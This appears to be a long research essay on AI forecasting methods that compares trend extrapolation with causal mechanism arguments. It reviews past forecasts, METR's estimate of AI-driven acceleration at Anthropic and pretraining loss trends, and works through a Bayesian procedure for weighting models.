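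Participants also noticed when a mechanism was missing. In about one in six substantive complaints about the satellite story, they said it described a disrupted day without explaining how an attack would cause the disruption or how better security would prevent it. The most common kind of praise for the story came from people who learned from it how much they depended on satellites, for instance to pay by card, and found this causal link convincing.

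These comments suggest that an audience may welcome a causal link but dispute the details around it. But the experiments compared stories with other stories or with unrelated writing, so they can't show how persuasive a causal account would be compared with a growth curve. The personal details, the participant's own writing and the AI's suggestions were also tested together, and Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the effects immediately afterward.

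### An experiment that would settle the question

The complaint about discounted pathways contrasts general talk of growth with a detailed causal account, so the two arguments differ in both level of detail and kind of support. An experiment has to vary these separately. Every participant could read the same forecast, for example that by the end of 2027 AI systems will complete software projects that take a skilled person a month. Each participant would then read one of four supporting texts, which argue from either a trend or a mechanism, in either general or detailed terms.

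| | General | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trend** | AI systems have been improving exponentially, and they will go on doing so. | The length of tasks that AI can finish doubles about every four months. It has reached a work week, and a work month is about two doublings away. |
| **Mechanism** | AI systems help people to build better AI systems. | AI agents write a laboratory's code, which lets it run more experiments. The results show researchers how to train the next agents on longer projects. |

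The full texts would have the same length, reading difficulty, named source and stated confidence. Using one source would avoid the flaw in Hoeken's experiment. None of the texts would mention disasters or lost jobs, since Meikle found that people agree less with unpleasant conclusions. A fifth group would read the forecast with an irrelevant text of the same length, because irrelevant texts can look persuasive, as AI Impacts' argument about music showed.

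Participants would type in a probability instead of rating their concern. Half would also give one before reading the argument, so researchers could check whether answering first affects the later answer. Everyone would answer again a month later. Researchers should ask separately how good the argument was, because Hoeken's readers praised the causal argument without accepting its conclusion.

The experiment also needs forecasts of slow progress, such as that AI systems will still be unable to complete month-long projects at the end of 2029. The supporting trend could be the record of earlier technologies whose growth slowed, and the mechanism could be a chip shortage. If mechanisms persuade less than trends for both fast and slow forecasts, people discount mechanisms whatever the conclusion. If mechanisms do worse only for fast forecasts, it is more likely that people resist the conclusion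 or demand extra proof from anyone who predicts a break with the past. If detailed texts do worse than general ones for both trends and mechanisms, people object to detail, and their objection has little to do with whether the argument is causal.

Researchers would need to test several forecasts of each kind, because any single topic could produce a misleading result. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, researchers need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, or nearly 2,000 people for five groups. Detecting a two-point difference, which is closer to the average change in AI Impacts' main poll, requires about 2,450 people per group, or more than 12,000 in total. Having each person judge several forecasts would reduce these numbers.

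Even in a large experiment, a growth curve and a causal account of the same length and from the same source may not be equally good evidence, and readers who are moved more by the better evidence are not making a mistake. To account for this, researchers could ask experienced forecasters to rate beforehand how far each text ought to change a person's estimate. They could also choose forecasts that will prove right or wrong within a year or two and check which texts brought readers closer to the outcome.

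## Which forecasts came closer to what happened

A persuasive argument can still produce a bad forecast, so both kinds of argument also need to be checked against what happened. Not every forecast can be sorted by type, because few forecasters explained their reasons in enough detail. But by late 2026 many questions about AI had clear answers, and most forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve.

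### The 2022 tournament

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had been settled. Three of them were about AI scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

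| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid progress in language models probably helped cause all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities in each column treats the outcomes as independent and makes the experts' forecasts about 65 times better supported than the superforecasters', which probably overstates the experts' advantage.

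The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

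The institute also compared people with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made the median slightly more accurate than predicting no change but no more accurate than extending the trend.

This is good evidence for trend arguments over unaided judgment. It is weaker evidence against mechanism arguments, because the institute scored groups of people and did not separate those who reasoned about causes from those who did not. Many questions suited the simple rules, since they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The Olympiad question suited them badly, because in 2022 there was hardly any series of Olympiad results to extend.

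### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about the same result in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through growth that looked smooth on many measures, including investment and revenue. Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary years followed by a sudden break. Christiano thought these views should produce different predictions about everyday events, and offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky replied that both of them would extend straight trend lines over the next few years wherever they were available, so their predictions might not differ until it was too late to learn from the outcome.

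The Olympiad was one of the few questions they disagreed on. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold by the end of 2025. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to about 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

Neither figure came from a well-measured trend or a detailed causal model. Christiano planned to draw roughly straight lines through the results of early theorem-proving systems, but warned that nobody could extend such a line so far from so little data. Yudkowsky thought the methods of the time looked immature, and that a missing technique might do for theorem proving what a new kind of search had done for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players.

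AI won gold within the period, which counts in Yudkowsky's favor. The result was four times as likely under his forecast as under Christiano's first one, and twice as likely as under Christiano's revised one. If this bet were the only evidence, someone who had given both men equal credence should now give Yudkowsky 80% using Christiano's first forecast, or 67% using the revised one. Christiano had worked out how slowly such evidence accumulates. Suppose he gave 4% and Yudkowsky 12% to each of eight unlikely events. The evidence would favor Christiano by a factor of two if none of them happened, and Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6 if exactly one did.

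The bet also tested only part of the dispute. Yudkowsky said that huge economic growth before AI becomes dangerous would suggest Christiano was right, and that fast progress at the Olympiad would suggest he himself was right. That growth has not happened, but Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before a massive economic impact. The result is therefore better evidence against confident forecasts from a trend based on little data than against the idea that progress is usually smooth.

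### Where Todd's forecasts went wrong

Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, recorded the reasons for his forecasts more fully than most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of events with his forecasts and those of the LEAP panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming contest problems.

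| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | 3 hours (most of the panel), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

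Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd found that events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

His own errors are useful because he made both a causal claim and a numerical one. In March 2025 he argued that four causes of progress would all keep working through 2028: training on more text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before an answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have kept working so far, but he also estimated where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 if it continued, and about half of those estimates were too low.

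Todd attributes many of the low forecasts to uncertainty about which trend would continue. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. In early 2025 Todd didn't know whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old rate and the new. If the old rate is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the midpoint is 1.45, which gives about three quarters of the progress that followed.

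The loss is larger for a quantity that keeps doubling. Over the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026, a time horizon grows 4.9-fold if it doubles every seven months and 16-fold if it doubles every four. A doubling time of 5.5 months, halfway between the two, gives 7.5-fold growth, less than half of the faster forecast. The midpoint also has no causal explanation, because the new training methods would either keep working or lose their effect, and neither would produce steady growth at the halfway rate.

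Todd's other error was to read low test scores on a linear scale. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score of 2% doubles every few months, it reaches 64% after five doublings. Someone who sees the first doubling as a gain of two percentage points, and expects the same gain each time, would predict only 12%. Todd follows AI professionally, but he showed the same exponential growth bias that Meikle measured. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

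Revenue forecasts went wrong for a different reason. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. When two companies grow at different constant rates, their combined growth speeds up because the faster one makes up more of the total. For example, if one company starts with $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A forecast that extends only the total's past growth rate will be too low, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

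Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He went wrong by relying on a causal argument for slow progress, expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

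The review covers only a few dozen numbers, and Todd graded his own forecasts. Most of the measures concern tests and revenue, where progress has been fastest. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters therefore underestimated what AI systems can do, but the record doesn't show that they underestimated every consequence.

### AI 2027 at 70 to 90% of its pace

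*AI 2027* came closer than most forecasts, though it was too fast overall. In an August 2026 assessment cited by Todd, its own authors found that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in the story. That put the world about two to five months behind the scenario, 16 months after publication. Its revenue figure was too low. In the story, the largest AI company is earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's actual rate that month was about $65 billion.

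This is a good result for a story that many readers dismissed as science fiction, and it weakens the argument that a forecast with so many details must be useless. But it is only modest evidence for the research feedback loop, because the part of the story that can be checked so far consists largely of systems improving along existing trends, and the loop becomes dominant in the story only in 2027. A forecaster who extended the faster curve and ignored the loop would also have got much of 2025 and 2026 right.

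The *AI 2027* team also graded its own scenario, and the overall pace of 70% depends on how much weight the team gave each event. But the score still distinguishes *AI 2027* from forecasts of little change, because no choice of weights could have produced 70% if AI had made no progress after April 2025.

### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

The best-known earlier forecast combined causes and trends more formally. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a report known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, using biological comparisons such as the computation performed by a human brain over a lifetime and by the whole of evolution. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would lower that requirement, how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend.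 In her median case, enough computing power would be available by the early 2050s.

That date is still in the future, so nobody can score it directly. But one input, the rate of algorithmic progress, was far too low. Very little research on it existed in 2020. Cotra relied on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months, and she rounded the rate of progress down.

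Language models have since become about three times as efficient to train each year. Over ten years, halving the compute needed for training every 16 months reduces it by a factor of about 180, while a threefold annual improvement reduces it by a factor of about 59,000, roughly 330 times as much. Rounding the rate up instead of down would not have closed this gap.

Some critics suspect that Cotra would have changed other inputs if the date had come out too early to sound respectable, and that the error therefore mattered less than it appears to. The algorithm input does little to support this, since she had only one study to use. But when she shortened her forecast in 2022, she listed about five reasons, none of which was simply a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, and she attributed the changes mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events. The model could therefore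 have reasonably produced an earlier date in 2020.

The failure does not favor either kind of argument. Cotra was right that computing power and better algorithms would drive progress together, but she went wrong by extending a trend that one study had measured in one field. Every mechanism argument that gives a date needs trends for its inputs, and any of those trends can fail in the ways a trend argument can.

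### A speedup that the causal model did not expect

The most demanding test of 2026 was whether the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI development, was happening. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

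The main measurement, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, showed that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the 0.9 increase over the earlier rate is about 0.7, which fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

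The group's August model had given a speedup of this size less than a 4% chance, even with its most aggressive settings. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speedup is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. On this question, the original scenario came closer than the model the group had spent a year and a half correcting and extending.

The result supports the mechanism but counts against the model's numbers. Extending Anthropic's earlier scores would have predicted no speedup. The model did predict one, and for the right reason if METR is correct, but the speedup came earlier than predicted. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the miss but reached no strong conclusion.

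They then kept only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In these, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers is February 2027. The median is later if the histories must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves the least trust because it comes from a few extreme results of a model that had just failed, and those results share whatever assumptions made it fail.

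#### How much faster the researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unpublished evidence, checks whether the causal account is consistent. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, so algorithms must have improved enough to account for the whole speedup. If algorithms provide a share s of normal growth, doubling total growth requires them to improve

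(1 + s) / s

times as fast. This is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments are equally important, research output grows with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold speedup requires four to nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that each researcher must now be working about ten times as fast as without AI. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

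The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because Cotra chose round values for quantities that nobody has measured well, and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. Her calculation is more useful for showing what else must be true if METR is right. If careful trials found that AI made Anthropic's researchers only twice as productive, then under her assumptions AI could not be the main cause of the acceleration.

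#### What the public can check

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping competitors. The redactions cover key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details about bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing the speedup to AI. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Outsiders can therefore check part of the claim that progress sped up, but they can hardly check the claim that AI caused the speedup, which is the one that tests the mechanism.

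Anthropic has provided some supporting evidence. In the documents for its planned stock offering, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. But METR and Anthropic used the same private data, so their agreement adds less evidence than a second investigation would.

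#### Other explanations

The public data are also consistent with at least one other explanation. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), proposes that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI when its progress sped up in late 2025. The industry's speedup in 2024 was a speedup at OpenAI, which had started to train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier rate until late 2025, when the rate roughly doubled. By then, people could credit coding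 agents. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and the same training method could explain both speedups.

METR partly allows for this, accepting that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025 and attributing to AI mainly the fact that progress is still so fast. If reinforcement learning is responsible, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024, whereas it could keep rising as the models improve if AI research labor is responsible. But a steady pace would not show which explanation is right, because on Cotra's account AI has to help more and more just to keep progress from slowing.

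A sudden jump could also account for part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits METR's published graph with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos class of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had ruled out a jump with no change in the growth rate, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration fits well. If that is right, the lasting speedup is closer to 1.6 than to 2, and AI's share of it would be smaller still.

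Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This matters because a shortage of computing power was the main reason to expect the loop to stall. But the details are redacted, and the index measures well-specified tasks with clear answers. The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly strong, but the case that AI caused most of the speedup depends largely on trusting METR.

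### The break in pretraining loss

A second series, pretraining loss, broke its trend in 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss on its own code for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

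Extending the earlier line would have given a badly wrong forecast, so the result counts against the simplest trend argument. The feedback loop would also produce this kind of upward bend, but a bend can have other causes, and OpenAI's recent history includes one.

*gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the research went at an ordinary pace, but its results appeared on the chart at the same time. OpenAI then trained larger models in quick succession with computing power it already had.

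The size of the fall doesn't rule out the backlog explanation. At the new rate, the loss drops by about 0.117 in the nine months from February to November, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Two years of delayed work might still explain this, because if pretraining had stalled, the old rate was unusually low and two normal years would have lowered the loss by more than that rate suggests. The decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up if the backlog is the cause, but not if AI is speeding up research.

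Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes, including Epoch's, show no break for OpenAI's models to match the one in their loss. In a research note of December 5, METR hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which would affect the indexes but not the loss.

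The gap is a reason not to count OpenAI's loss as a second confirmation of what METR found at Anthropic. METR's evidence there was a faster rise in a capability index, but at OpenAI the index stayed on trend while the loss did not. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A developer can therefore make models much more useful without changing the loss, or lower the loss before users see any benefit.

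### Comparison classes and accuracy

Forecasters' written explanations allow a more general test. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used computer text analysis to compare explanations from several forecasting tournaments in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* The best forecasters more often referred to comparison classes (another name for reference classes) and weighed conflicting considerations. Training and teamwork made forecasters more accurate and also shifted their explanations in this direction.

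This evidence supports the outside view on geopolitical questions. It can't show how much using comparison classes helped, because skilled forecasters do many things differently and the training taught more than one habit. The advantage also doesn't seem to carry over to AI. Superforecasters have the best records on geopolitical questions, but they gave the lowest probabilities to the AI results in the 2022 tournament and were among the furthest behind on the LEAP panel.

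A likely reason is the choice of reference class, which also divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. A forecaster who groups AI with technologies in general will expect little change from year to year, while one who uses AI's own record since 2019 will expect a great deal.

### Technical and political forecasts

AI forecasts have also been more accurate on some subjects than others. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), Cleo Nardo reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its technical predictions mostly held up. As Kokotajlo expected, text predictors became chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which Nardo counts as correct. He also expected AI assistants to be everywhere in 2026.

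Kokotajlo's political and cultural predictions did worse. He expected a large surge in AI propaganda, an internet split into separate systems by ideology, and AI systems that changed many people's political views. He now says that propaganda grew less than he had feared and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. It had China centralizing its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

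Nardo's explanation is that technical forecasters could follow straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the results sounded like science fiction. No such line shows how voters will respond to job losses or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Forecasters have to reason about the causes of these events, including decisions by a few people. If Nardo is right, mechanism arguments have a worse record partly because people use them on harder questions.

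The pattern also applies to forecasts of the research feedback loop. How quickly AI could speed up research is mostly a technical question, but the actual pace also depends on whether companies slow down, governments intervene or the supply of chips is interrupted. The AI Futures Project leaves the political response out of its model, so its dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A forecaster who doubts this assumption has reason to expect later dates even if they accept the technical model.

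Nardo counted individual claims from two scenarios that shared some authors, so the pattern could partly reflect what those people know best. The political claims may also have been bolder, since a prediction that the internet will divide by religion is easier to get wrong than one that chatbots will improve.

### The scenarios that nobody rereads

Selection bias is a more serious problem for all of this evidence. People still discuss *What 2026 Looks Like* because so much of it came true, while wrong scenarios from the same year have mostly been forgotten. Suppose 200 people each wrote a scenario, and each had a 2% chance of getting most of the technical details right by luck. About four would succeed, and they might seem to have an unusually good method. Nobody has counted how many scenarios people actually wrote.

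Trend arguments have the same problem in a less obvious form. Yudkowsky complained to Christiano that after a surprise, someone can always find a graph on which it looks smooth. There are dozens of AI benchmarks, and essays are more likely to cite a trend that continued than one that stopped. To compare the two kinds of argument fairly, a reviewer has to choose the trends and scenarios before knowing which ones proved accurate.

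Tournaments come closest to this. The 2022 questions, participants and probabilities were fixed in advance, and the institute reported the misses on hydrogen and carbon capture along with those on AI. The next questions will be settled in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

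## How a forecaster can weigh the two together

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the trend. But extending Anthropic's earlier scores would have missed the company's speedup in 2026. Forecasters therefore have reason to use both trend extrapolation and mechanism arguments, but they have to decide how much weight each deserves and avoid counting the same cause in both.

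### Combining models and then adjusting

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser tried to get past the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, in which each could reject the other's reference class and keep his own. He recommended using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for any cause they leave out. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city can combine online reviews, a friend's advice and how often they have enjoyed Asian food. If they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, they should adjust the forecast, because none of those sources accounts for the fruit's effect.

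Muehlhauser thought past cases are the best guide when they have a similar causal structure to the new one, and that causal reasoning does better when forecasters understand the causes well and know of few similar cases. His example was how fast a single processor carries out instructions, which had risen for decades. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected the speed to keep rising, but one who considered the chips' energy use and heat would have expected it to stall around 2005. It stalled in 2004.

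A researcher working for Muehlhauser looked into whether anyone had predicted this in advance. He found that the semiconductor industry had warned in its roadmaps that it might hit a wall between 2003 and 2005, but he found nobody who had predicted that it would. The roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still listed processor speeds that turned out to be far too high, and the industry cut them sharply only in the 2007 edition. The industry described these figures as targets rather than predictions, which partly excuses them. Even so, engineers knew the cause and roughly the date, and their published numbers still followed the old trend. Knowing why a trend might bend improves a forecast only if the forecaster changes the numbers to reflect it.

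In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo objected to the common practice of making a few outside-view forecasts, adding an inside-view forecast if one feels expert enough, and averaging them all with weights chosen by intuition. He denied that Tetlock recommends this or that the forecasting tournaments support it. He suggested that forecasters name their actual evidence instead. "I doubled my estimate because things usually take longer than people expect" is better than "on the outside view, this seems unlikely", because a listener can see that the factor of two is a guess and that data could replace it.

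Some readers thought he went too far. One reviewer wrote that remembering to take the outside view often improved their forecasts, and that misuse of a term is a poor reason to abandon it. Another kept both terms to distinguish broadly between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. The labels can remind a forecaster to look for a kind of evidence they have neglected, but they don't help the forecaster decide how much weight to give it. In 2026, Kokotajlo gave more practical advice, which was to extend the trend first and then ask what would change it.

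### A procedure

The following steps put these proposals in order, using an invented claim about AI research.

1. State the claim without its story. For example: by the end of 2029, AI systems will choose, run and interpret nearly all the experiments at a leading AI company. This can come true whichever company it is and whatever governments do in the meantime.
2. Extend the trend. If the work requires a time horizon of ten work years, the best systems are about nine doublings short. That takes 32 months at 3.6 months per doubling, 36 months at four, and 63 months at seven. If it requires 100 years, even the fastest of these rates takes until mid-2030.
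3. List the causes that have sustained the trend, such as growth in computing power and staff, and ask whether each will last until 2029.
4. Check whether the proposed mechanism is already one of those causes.
5. Estimate when the mechanism would move the measurements visibly off the trend line.
6. Before the next data arrive, write down how probable each model makes the results that might come.

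### Counting a cause twice

A trend fitted to past data already includes the effects of whatever produced it. Cotra explains that before AI gave much help, companies increased their research staff at a roughly steady exponential rate. Together with growing computing power, this made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds extra progress for all the researchers companies will hire counts the hiring twice.

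AI's help with its own development is harder to account for, because it affects only the recent data. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, and AI's help accounts for seven of the extra nine points. A forecaster who multiplies the recent rate by 1.7 to include that help predicts about 32 points a year, which counts the help twice because the 19 points already include it. They could instead start from 10 points and add the effects of AI and the other causes, or start from 19 and add only the effect of further growth in AI's help.

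Even this last addition can be too large, because a straight line at the faster rate already assumes that AI's help is growing. Suppose software quality doubles each time total research to date doubles, and hiring and new chips double research effort once a year. Software quality then also doubles once a year. For it to double every six months instead, AI must first double research effort, and effort must then double twice a year. Hiring and chips provide one of those yearly doublings, so AI must provide the other. After two years, AI must be multiplying research effort by eight to keep the faster line straight. The feedback loop bends that line upward only if AI's contribution more than doubles each year.

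### When a departure becomes visible

A real mechanism can have no visible effect on the data for a year. The table compares two scenarios that both start from a horizon of one work week in November 2026. In the first, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In the second, the first doubling also takes 3.6 months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months later | Steady doublings | Shortening doublings | Ratio |
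|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 work weeks | 3.3 work weeks | 1.05 |
| 12 | 2.4 work months | 3.4 work months | 1.4 |
| 16 | 5.2 work months | 11.4 work months | 2.2 |
| 24 | 2 work years | 27.5 work years | 13.6 |

METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from about half to about twice the central estimate. With measurements that uncertain, a single result could not reliably distinguish the two versions until about March 2028. A forecaster should therefore not treat an ordinary-looking 2027 as proof that the loop doesn't work this way.

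A forecaster who writes the expectation down can also notice when it fails. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. METR's first measurement of GPT-5 that month was a little over two hours. Because he had named a number, he could tell that progress had been somewhat faster than before but well short of what those arguments suggested.

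### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster considers three models of the claim about AI doing nearly all the research. In the trend model, horizons keep doubling at the recent rate. In the loop model, AI's help makes each doubling shorter. In the slowdown model, chips or training data run short. The forecaster gives each model a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one, and works out how likely the claim is under each. The overall forecast is the weighted average:

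0.40 × 30% + 0.35 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 35.5%

The forecaster also writes down the probability of a visible acceleration under each model, defined as a horizon at least twice the trend line by the end of March 2028. If the acceleration happens, Bayes' rule gives each model's new weight as its old weight multiplied by the probability of acceleration under that model, divided by the sum of these products for all three models. For the loop model, this is (0.35 × 0.40) / 0.165, or about 0.85.

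| Model | Weight before | Chance of the claim | Chance it gave to the acceleration | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.40 | 30% | 5% | 0.12 |
| Loop | 0.35 | 60% | 40% | 0.85 |
| Slowdown | 0.25 | 10% | 2% | 0.03 |

With the new weights, the forecast rises to about 55%. New weights alone could not raise it above 60%, because that is the claim's highest chance under any model. But the acceleration also puts AI closer to doing the research, so the chance under each model should rise too. If those chances become 45%, 75% and 12%, the overall forecast is about 69%.

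These figures have to be consistent with the earlier ones. Under the loop model, the claim had a 60% probability overall, and an acceleration had a 40% chance. If the claim's probability rises to 75% after an acceleration, it must fall to 50% without one, since 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%. Doing the same for the other models gives an overall forecast of about 29% without an acceleration. Someone who would raise their forecast to 69% after an acceleration but leave it at 35.5% without one is being inconsistent.

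People may have made this mistake when they reacted to METR's study of Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, found their updates suspiciously asymmetric. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought that many people were only now catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress, and asked what they had expected such a report to contain. A report that someone expected should barely change their forecast, but they can check how surprised they ought to be only if they wrote down a probability beforehand.

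#### How much depends on the assumed probabilities

The result depends heavily on the probability of the acceleration under each model, and only the ratios between these probabilities matter. The next table changes only these probabilities and keeps the original weights and chances that the claim is true.

| Trend | Loop | Slowdown | New weight of the loop | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 0.85 | 55% |
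| 20% | 40% | 2% | 0.62 | 48% |
| 19% | 45% | 17% | 0.58 | 44% |
| 20% | 20% | 2% | 0.45 | 43% |
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.36 | 38% |

The row that starts with 19% allows for unreliable measurement. It assumes that a study has a 90% chance of reporting a real acceleration and a 15% chance of reporting one when nothing has changed. Allowing for these errors removes more than half of the increase from 35.5% to 55%. The concern is realistic because METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems.

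In the last row, the loop model predicts an eventual acceleration but assigns only a 4% chance to one this early. The acceleration is then almost no evidence for the loop over the trend, even though it is the kind of event a feedback loop should produce. A forecaster can't count an event as a success for a mechanism if the written version of that mechanism made the event very unlikely. The AI Futures Project's August model was in a similar position when METR published its findings.

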